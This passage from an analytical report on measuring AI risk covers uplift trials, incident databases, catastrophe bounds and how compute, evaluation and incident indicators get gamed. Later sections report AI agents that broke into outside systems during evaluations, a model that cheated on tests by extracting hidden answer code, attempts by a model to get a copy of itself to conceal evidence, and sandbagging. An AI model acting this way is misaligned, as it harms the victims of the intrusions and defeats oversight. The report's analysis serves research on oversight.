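The pooled estimate is more informative, but it is still compatible with AI slightly lowering novices' chance of success, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it. It therefore doesn't show that AI gives novices no help. It does make a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely, at least for these novices, tasks and models. It is weak evidence about trained biologists or the more capable models released since.

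In a risk model, the trial would inform only the probability that an attack succeeds. Estimates of how many people would attempt one, and how many would die if it succeeded, would have to come from elsewhere. Murray and colleagues cite Righetti and Halstead, who try to connect the probability of success to the overall risk. They ask, for example, how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would grow if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

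Trials are also expensive, and some are impossible, since no researcher can recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI. Trials can test only models that already exist. Benchmarks let experts consider a model that nobody has built yet, which gives more warning but again relies on guesswork.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for quantification is that it makes disagreements specific. In the December study, some experts expected AI to bring new groups into ransomware. Others answered that technical skill is not the main barrier, because newcomers have to be accepted by an established gang, and one gang, LockBit, had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Investigators can watch for new groups, but they would have much less to look for if the claim were only that AI "significantly" increases cyber risk. Murray and colleagues point out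 that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it.

The method is weakest for harms that have never happened. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a nuclear facility, the estimate without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Someone therefore has to choose an absolute number of future attackers with no record to start from. The absence of recent biological attacks suggests an upper limit on the current rate, but it is little help in predicting how the rate would change if many more people had the necessary skills.

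False precision is another danger, because people may remember a figure of $50 million and forget the range around it. Roel Dobbe, a researcher in system safety, goes further, arguing that probabilistic methods may be unsuitable for AI altogether because its failures come from complex interactions between people, institutions and technology. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as approximate and add safety margins. That defence is fair, but those industries have decades of operating records, while the AI risk models rely on small groups of experts and, for most of the cyber scenarios, on estimates from an AI model.

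Attackers and defenders also change their methods. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them, and that ransom payments vary widely from year to year. Their models leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI. If banks start checking every changed invoice by telephone, an email-writing model with the same score will cause less harm than before. Regulating carbon dioxide does not change how it warms the atmosphere, but a conversion from AI scores to harm would need regular revision as people adapt, even if the benchmark never changed.

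Whether a range of $12.5 million to $200 million is precise enough depends on the decision. It shows that expected harm exceeds $1 million a year, so a safeguard costing much less than that is probably worth having if it would prevent most of the harm. But the range is far too wide for a regulator who wants to charge developers for each extra point on a benchmark.

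## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

SaferAI's researchers did not compare their risk models with the attacks that followed. A record of real incidents would be the natural comparison. Incident counts also need no theory of how compute or a test score leads to harm, because the harm has already happened. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and write it down, so the count depends on those steps as well as on the amount of harm.

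### Who counts, and what they count

Most public counts of AI incidents come from three databases. Volunteers send news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide what to publish. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository works in much the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material.

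The AIID and OECD totals in the table come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, and the older AIAAIC total comes from Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | Events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to it, are separate | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |
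| AIAAIC | Sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 905 in May 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few frontier developers | No duty to publish |

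The OECD's incident total is more than six times the AIID's, although both rely mainly on news. Part of the gap arises because the OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a story about a lawsuit, published a year after the event, can become a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends. The AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene argue that one of its entries, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

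In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases, removed duplicates and dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier.

Incident reports required by law could become a better source, since companies know about failures that never reach the news. For now, these reports add nothing to the public count. In the EU, they go to national authorities or to the Commission's AI Office, depending on the kind of system, and nobody is responsible for combining them.

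Even a narrow question can have several answers. One such question, from the classification paper, is how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States came to them for support.

| Method | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases those AIID entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
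| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| OECD entries without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimate from data on chatbot use | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two entries account for almost all of the very large figure in the second row. One reports an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other reports a survey of harmful chatbot characters. The number of people mentioned in the entries therefore rose far more than the number of entries, which rose sixfold.

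### Six filters

An event has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model unfairly turns down people from certain postcodes:

1. Detection: somebody has to notice the harm. Each applicant sees only a refusal.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise that an AI system was at fault, rather than a strict bank manager.
3. Recording: somebody has to make a record, and it has to survive.
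4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who reports it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up that report.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. If half of the events that reach each filter get through it, the share that the database counts is

0.5^6 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Out of 10,000 harmful events, about 156 would appear. Now suppose that newspapers hire more technology reporters, and the disclosure filter lets through 75% instead of 50%:

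0.5^5 × 0.75 ≈ 2.3%

The database would then list about 234 events. The count has gone up by half, and the amount of harm has not changed.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are even less reliable. A harm that passes each of the six filters 90% of the time would appear 729 times as often as an equally common harm that passes each one 30% of the time (3^6 = 729). A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is close to the first case, and harm from the credit-scoring model is close to the second, especially in a country with few English-language reporters.

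Incident counts can still show trends if the share of events missing from the database stays constant. If a database always misses 98% of events, its count will still double when the number of events doubles. But for AI, press attention and reporting rules, which both affect that share, have changed quickly.

### Which harms get through

The databases over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can draw public attention to it. They probably omit slow harm altogether. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIID and the AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over years, such as a loss of human creativity.

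The count also depends on a few people. Agarwal and Nene found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. If one of them had stopped submitting for a year, the database might have recorded fewer incidents even if AI had become no safer.

Press coverage can also lead to more press coverage, and the AIID mainly collects newspaper articles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that an AIID blog post in 2026 described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

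Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that must tell investors about important risks in reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company itself had reported the incident in 33 cases, or 1.7%. Because these filings serve investors, a company may be within its rights to leave out an incident that costs it little. But the filings add almost nothing to the count, even though they are among the few public documents in which a company risks a lawsuit for misleading readers.

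Among companies that publish figures, those that search harder for incidents report more of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) averaged several of OpenAI's figures for notices about harmful content and action taken against it. The average grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Some of the growth in the safety figures probably reflects better detection. A rival with no moderators would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Companies also have other reasons to keep incidents quiet.

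### Harm per use

If 100 incidents occur in a million uses one year and 200 occur in four million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. Calculating the rate requires knowing how much people use the product.

The self-harm case shows how much guesswork this takes. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15%, and some figures on how often its models responded badly. The classification paper applied these figures to all chatbot users in the United States. It estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million, and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. The failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of failures rose by two-thirds. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots, whose market share was growing,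 behaved like ChatGPT. With rough allowances for error, the paper gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Most of the remaining probability is that the data are inconclusive.

The method mostly fails for deliberate misuse, because criminals do not publish how many attacks they attempt and failed attacks usually go unreported. The paper applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either.

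Trout and colleagues attempted something broader, an equivalent for AI of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and one set of safety disclosures each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.26:

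incidents per unit of use = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20

The rate fell by about 80% in two years. Leaving out any single series gives a figure between 0.11 and 0.31. Trout and colleagues also left out two series at a time, and the rate fell in 44 of the 45 combinations.

Trying many combinations does not help if most of the series share a fault, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge several. They have three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm, harm that companies prevented, and claims that no court has tested. Reasoning models inflate token counts, and the usage figures come mostly from consumers, although the report is about AI agents in business. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in whether insurers can cover AI.

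The most serious doubt concerns under-reporting. As AI failures become routine, journalists may stop writing about them, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this effect is large. The true rate could have stayed the same only if the share of incidents counted fell about fivefold, which would happen if each of the six filters let through about a quarter less than before. A real fall in the rate still seems more likely than not, given how fast usage grew, but its size is unknown.

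The index also gives a trivial incident the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues think the worst cases have become worse, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If so, the harm from a typical incident could be rising while incidents per use fall.

### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete reports, and the public-health paper borrows three of their corrections.

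The model first corrects for delays in reporting. If past experience shows that only 40% of a month's incidents come to light within three months, then 20 known incidents suggest about 50 in total. The model then adjusts for exposure by dividing incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Finally, it uses Google searches as a measure of public attention and removes the part of the trend that attention can explain. It uses the corrected figures to estimate which phase a type of incident has reached, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

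Self-driving cars offer an unusually good test of incident data because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to state each year how far the cars have driven. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to no more than 0.20. The phases derived from the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

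The paper concludes that no such model is adequate without experts who know the industry. It then shows how someone could use the AIID's reports to pick out the main turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This demonstration is less convincing than the negative result, because the same researchers had already analysed the collision data.

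There is no official record of deepfakes to compare the counts with. Here the corrections do change the result, moving the start of the rise from 2023, when the raw count surged, to March 2022. But the measure of use is the number of "stars" (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. It does not capture use by criminals who pay for commercial apps.

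### Delay, and the break-ins of 2026

The median gap between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed it was 117 days, among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter. It depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the public-health paper, the delay averages 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 is one day.

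In 2026, AI agents belonging to leading developers attacked or probed computer systems that belonged to other organisations.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July, with detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July |
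| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face break-in became public quickly because the victim announced it, but identifying the attacker took longer. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. In the Anthropic cases, which Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), more than three months may have passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. The Associated Press reported the probing of government websites in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

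Evaluations revealed the ability involved earlier than incident reports did. In April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network. The evaluation gave little or no warning of Anthropic's earliest breaches, which also date from April, but anyone relying on incident reports would not have learned of those breaches until the end of July.

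AISI had told its model to attack, however, so the result did not show that agents would leave a test and attack a real company. A regulator who read AISI's report in April would have worried about criminals using such a model. In a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack (August 2026), METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

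The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches both began during evaluations, so whether they count depends on the definition. The AIID's definition is broad enough to include them. The OECD's definition covers the development of AI as well as its use, so they would be incidents if they caused harm and hazards if they didn't. Californian law is harder to apply, but even the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. How many incidents to count is also debatable. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a database would probably list it as one incident.

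### Catastrophes that have not happened

Suppose that no AI-assisted attack has killed a thousand people in the past four years. This is good news, but it says surprisingly little about the risk. If such attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is

e^(−4r)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for r gives

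r = ln(20) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.75 a year

Four years without an attack are therefore compatible with an average of three attacks every four years. By the same method, it would take 300 years without an attack to show that the rate is below one a century.

Assuming a constant rate is also too generous for a technology that changes so fast. If the rate had doubled each year, the risk would have been low for most of the four years, and the absence of attacks in that time would be weaker evidence of the present rate. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of about 2.2 attacks a year by the end of the fourth year.

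The risk may be far below these bounds. There may be good reasons to think so, such as the difficulty of making a biological weapon, but they have to come from evidence other than the incident count.

### Can near misses fill the gap?

Refineries have the same problem with explosions, so Hopkins suggests counting leaks. The equivalent for AI would be counting near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment or a criminal who gets dangerous instructions from a model but fails to carry them out. The AIID already accepts reports of near harm, and the OECD lists thousands of hazards.

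To turn near misses into a rate of catastrophes, one has to know how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe:

catastrophes a year = near misses a year × share that become catastrophes

Suppose there have been 100 near misses in four years and no catastrophe. By the same reasoning as before, the share could be as high as about 3%. At 25 near misses a year, that allows up to about 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same bound we already had from four years without a catastrophe. Recording 1,000 near misses instead would not change this bound, because the upper limit on the share would fall to 0.3% while the number of near misses per year rose tenfold.

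Near misses lower the bound only if investigators learn what kept them from becoming disasters. In the Hugging Face case, investigators would want to know how many more safeguards the agents would have had to defeat to do serious damage, and how likely each was to hold. This again requires a risk model, but starting from an observed failure involves less guesswork than starting from a benchmark score.

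A simpler use of near misses is to find faulty barriers, which an engineer can repair without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, and a company can check its other evaluations for the same mistake. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US standards agency, NIST, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. If it worked, the number of reported near misses would rise at first, as it does in chemical plants, but the rise would not show whether AI had become more dangerous.

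### The case for counting incidents

Despite these faults, an incident count is the only one of the three indicators that measures harm directly. Training compute and evaluation scores are useful only if they predict harm, and checking whether they do requires a record of harm.

Incidents also reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. When Li and colleagues reviewed 499 incidents involving generative AI, they found a harm, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", that was missing from the published lists they had started with. Most of the incidents hurt someone other than the user. A tester who studies only the conversation between a user and a model will miss harm to other people, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most victims were users. It used language models to classify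 the incidents, so the difference may come partly from the method and partly from the kinds of AI studied.

A single well-documented incident can be enough to act on, even if the total is unreliable. After one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its autonomous driving and several states opened investigations, neither of which required knowing how often such crashes occurred. To tell whether self-driving cars as a whole were becoming safer, California needed collision reports and mileage from every company, so it made both a condition of testing on its roads.

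## What happens to each indicator once rules depend on it?

When California made collision reports a condition of testing self-driving cars, it also gave companies a reason to report fewer collisions. They can lower the total either by driving more safely or by defining "collision" more narrowly.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

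### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error:

measured score = true ability + error

Choosing the highest score tends to favor lucky results. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard where random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, then publishes only the best result. On average, that result will be about 20 points too high, even though nobody has altered a score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

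Extremal failure occurs when pressure on a measure pushes people into conditions where the measure's old relationship to what it tracks no longer holds. Researchers estimated the relationship between compute and capability from models whose developers mostly had no legal reason to keep compute low. If a threshold leads developers to prefer small models and heavy distillation, estimates of those models' capabilities based on the old relationship will be too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the effect of measurement error, because the change in behaviour can be sharp.

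Causal failure happens when somebody acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A developer who rewards a model for length will get longer answers, but not more informative ones.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with different goals. In a well-known story that may be untrue, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. An AI developer would do something similar if it split a large training run into parts to keep each below a reporting threshold.

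In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. Incident reports could plausibly show the strong form. If a regulator fines companies for each incident they report, companies may investigate less and repeat accidents they could have prevented.

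### Acting on a cause or on a reading

A teacher can raise test scores by teaching better or by changing the marks. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second "metric manipulation", because it changes only the measure. Every indicator in the table can likewise fall either because what it measures has fallen or because someone has manipulated the figure.

| Indicator | A fall that reflects lower risk | A fall in the reading alone |
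|---|---|---|
| Emissions | A power station burns less coal | Its owner under-reports the coal |
| Training compute | A developer trains a smaller model | The developer leaves part of the training out of the total |
| Dangerous-capability score | The model is less capable | The evaluator gives the model less time or worse tools |
| Incident count | Fewer accidents happen | Fewer people report them |

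A real cut in emissions permanently prevents the warming those emissions would have caused, but a real cut in training compute only delays a capability, because the compute it requires keeps falling. Suppose a cap limits developers to a tenth of the compute they need for a dangerous capability. At the rates of progress researchers have estimated, they would still reach it between ten months and about two years later. That delay may be valuable if society uses it to prepare.

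Changing an incident count does not reduce harm, because the count only records harm. An evaluation score is also only a record, but it records the model's capability, which does cause harm. A regulator who demands lower scores therefore has to make sure that developers lower them by changing the model rather than the test.

### Training compute: splitting and relabelling

Developers measure their own training compute, since they know best what they ran. Heim and Koessler nevertheless consider compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a less capable model. They regard more efficient training methods as gradual technical progress rather than evasion. That is a fair description of developers' motives, but whatever the motive, more efficient training means that a fixed compute threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of capability.

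A developer can still falsify the record. The two standard estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, and the gap would not prove it had lied.

A developer could also split the training work among several cloud accounts or companies, or disguise it as something else, such as a weather simulation. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this with breaking up a large bank payment to avoid a report to the authorities. EU law counts all the compute that went into a model, so splitting does not lower the legal total, but it makes that total harder for others to reconstruct.

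So far, the evidence of such evasion is mainly warnings. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere, warns that companies may game thresholds "rather than meaningfully address risks". Christoph, who supports compute permits, also expects that regulators would have to stop companies from splitting training runs.

Cloud companies provide the main independent check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records for regulators and verify what developers report. Seferis and Fist think this would catch most splitting of training runs, because fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs and they already keep the necessary rental records. The companies would also have to share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator, which they only partly do today.

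Their aim is to slow hidden training from the usual 100 days or so to three years or more, by which time the best models will have advanced. This delay is reassuring about new capabilities at the frontier, but less so about biological weapons, since a model that can help build one will still be dangerous three years later.

Cloud records are no use when a developer owns its data centres, so researchers have also tried to recognise training from the chips' own readings, such as power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified 98.2% of workloads correctly overall, but only 43–87% of the most difficult disguised ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports tests in which disguise slowed training by 28–69%, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 139 and 326 days.

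False alarms would be common if hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were hidden training runs that resembled its test cases, the classifier would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 300 harmless jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false. The method also requires chips whose owners cannot tamper with the readings.

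### Evaluation scores: up for customers, down for regulators

Developers run many tests themselves, and outside evaluators depend on them for early access to models. The best-documented manipulation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

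Companies also receive data from the Arena that they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows how much a company could gain this way, but it isn't evidence that any company trained on the data to climb the leaderboard.

Developers can influence a score in a third way, by choosing the test settings, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer that discloses its settings can do all of this without making a false statement.

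Developers use all these techniques to raise scores, because a high place on a leaderboard attracts customers. A law that imposes duties on developers of models with dangerous capabilities gives them an incentive to get low scores, which are much easier to produce. A developer can set a small token budget, use basic tools and stop after the first few attempts. It can do this without intending to mislead anyone, by following last year's procedure. Erben and colleagues add that a developer could train or prompt a model to underperform, or submit a different version from the one it releases. Such deliberate underperformance by companies in response to rules about dangerous capabilities is still mostly feared rather than observed.

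Models themselves can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### When the model affects the measurement

Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI model may respond to being measured by working against the test. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

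The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the usual rule. If cheating counted as success, the model would have been far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

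None of the three rules is right for every purpose. An employer who wants working software should count the cheating as failure. But hackers also look for hidden material in computer systems, so a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would miss part of the danger by giving the model no credit for finding it. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

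A fall in recorded misbehaviour could mean either that the model is safer or that it is better at hiding what it does. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this kind of manipulation out of its experiments because the models were too weak for it, but expected that later ones might be capable of it.

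A model can also influence incident counts. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A model has no comparable influence over the count of its training compute, which comes from the developer's and the cloud company's records.

### Incident reports: narrow definitions and silence

An AI company usually holds the records of serious incidents that happen inside it. It can keep its count low without hiding anything if the legal definition is narrow, as California's is for the theft of model weights. A duty to report may also produce little information. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* claims that large developers are evading a similar duty, which requires them to publish summaries of their training data.

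Proven cases of companies concealing AI incidents they had to report are harder to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that companies report honestly, because successful concealment leaves no public record.

Victims are the most useful independent check, as Hugging Face was for the July 2026 break-in. With enough cases, a regulator could compare the two sides' reports, as biologists do when they estimate animal numbers from two separate counts. Suppose a company reports 50 incidents, victims and journalists report 40, and 20 are on both lists. The company has then reported half of the incidents outsiders know about. If it also reported half of the rest, the total is

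50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

If the company drops half of its reports at random, its list shrinks to 25 and the overlap to 10. The estimate is still 100, so the regulator can see that reporting has got worse. But a company that wants to hide incidents will drop the ones nobody else has noticed. Its list again shrinks to 25, but the overlap stays at 20, and the estimate falls to 50.

Only an insider is likely to reveal incidents without an outside victim. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. They suggest adding secure channels for anonymous reports if that protection proves too weak.

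### Do the remedies work?

Secret test sets make it harder for developers to train on the questions, but they do not stop a developer from publishing only its best result or testing a model with poor tools. Secrecy also helped errors in FrontierMath go unnoticed. To limit selective publication, Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score and cap how many versions a company can test at once, for example at three. A promise alone may not be enough. In December 2024 the Arena's organisers committed to showing all models to visitors at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues still saw differences afterwards.

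Better evidence supports audits of test logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of an airline customer-service benchmark and found that it had understated by nearly 50% how reliably leading agents could succeed in five out of five attempts, because some tasks were faulty or ambiguous. Logs have also exposed agents that changed the code that graded their work. Auditors can use complete logs to check for both weak tests and cheating, but only if the developer hands them over.

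Evaluators can also use tasks with no hidden answer to find. In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But human judges are slower than automatic marking and may disagree. The post that presents these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

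Records of actual use offer another check on test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can handle in real research. But the companies collect these data and decide what to publish, so this check is not fully independent either.

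Embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models, can learn things that no public test would show. METR evaluated Anthropic this way in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi about recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors), reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is compatible with METR's figure. The acceleration was clear only when the data included unreleased models, which outsiders normally cannot test.

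The published report left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not check all of METR's reasoning. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly limited, because OpenAI had to approve it and had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The European Commission's power to evaluate models, in force since August 2026, does not depend on a company's consent in the same way, but it is too new to have much of a record.

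Whistleblower protection is the least tested of these remedies for AI. It could still be the most important one for training compute, because engineers would know about false figures that pass every paperwork check.

### Which indicator holds up best?

Training compute remains the most reliable of the three indicators once rules depend on it. A developer that uses less compute gets a somewhat less capable model, and disguising how much it uses takes time. Cloud companies often have their own records of the compute used, and the model cannot change the total. Evaluation scores are easier to manipulate because a developer can lower them by testing less thoroughly. Incident counts depend on people who often have good reasons to keep quiet, but the counts become much more reliable when victims can report the same events.

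The drawback of choosing compute is that it is a less valid indicator of risk, because more efficient training and distillation both let a developer build a more capable model while staying lawfully below a threshold. A regulator could therefore receive accurate figures from every company and still miss a dangerous model. An evaluation would be more likely to find it, provided the evaluator had full access and enough time and computing power to test it properly.

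## Can several indicators together replace a common currency?

A regulator may want to use both training compute, which has reliable records, and evaluation scores, which are relevant to risk, but the two have no common unit. The regulator could convert them into one, as climate accounts convert methane into tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or keep them separate and agree in advance on how to respond to each combination of values.

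### What a common currency does

With a common currency, a government can add up risks from different sources, compare them, cap the total, tax each unit and let companies trade. All of these depend on a stable exchange rate. Climate accounts count a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of CO2, so a farm that emits one tonne less methane can offset a factory that emits 28 tonnes more CO2. If a tonne of methane caused only as much warming as 10 tonnes of CO2, every such exchange would add to warming while the official total stayed the same.

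Many decisions need much less.

| Task | What it requires | Common currency needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which models to inspect | A threshold on an early indicator | No |
| Require safeguards before release | A threshold on capability and a test of the safeguards | No |
| Follow one kind of harm over time | A count and a measure of use | No |
| Divide a safety budget between two risks | A rough ranking of expected harm | Partly |
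| Judge a model's overall risk | A rule for combining risks | Only if low risk in one area can make up for high risk in another |
| Cap and trade risk | Equal harm per unit, whatever the source | Yes |
| Tax risk according to the harm | The size of the harm per unit | Yes |

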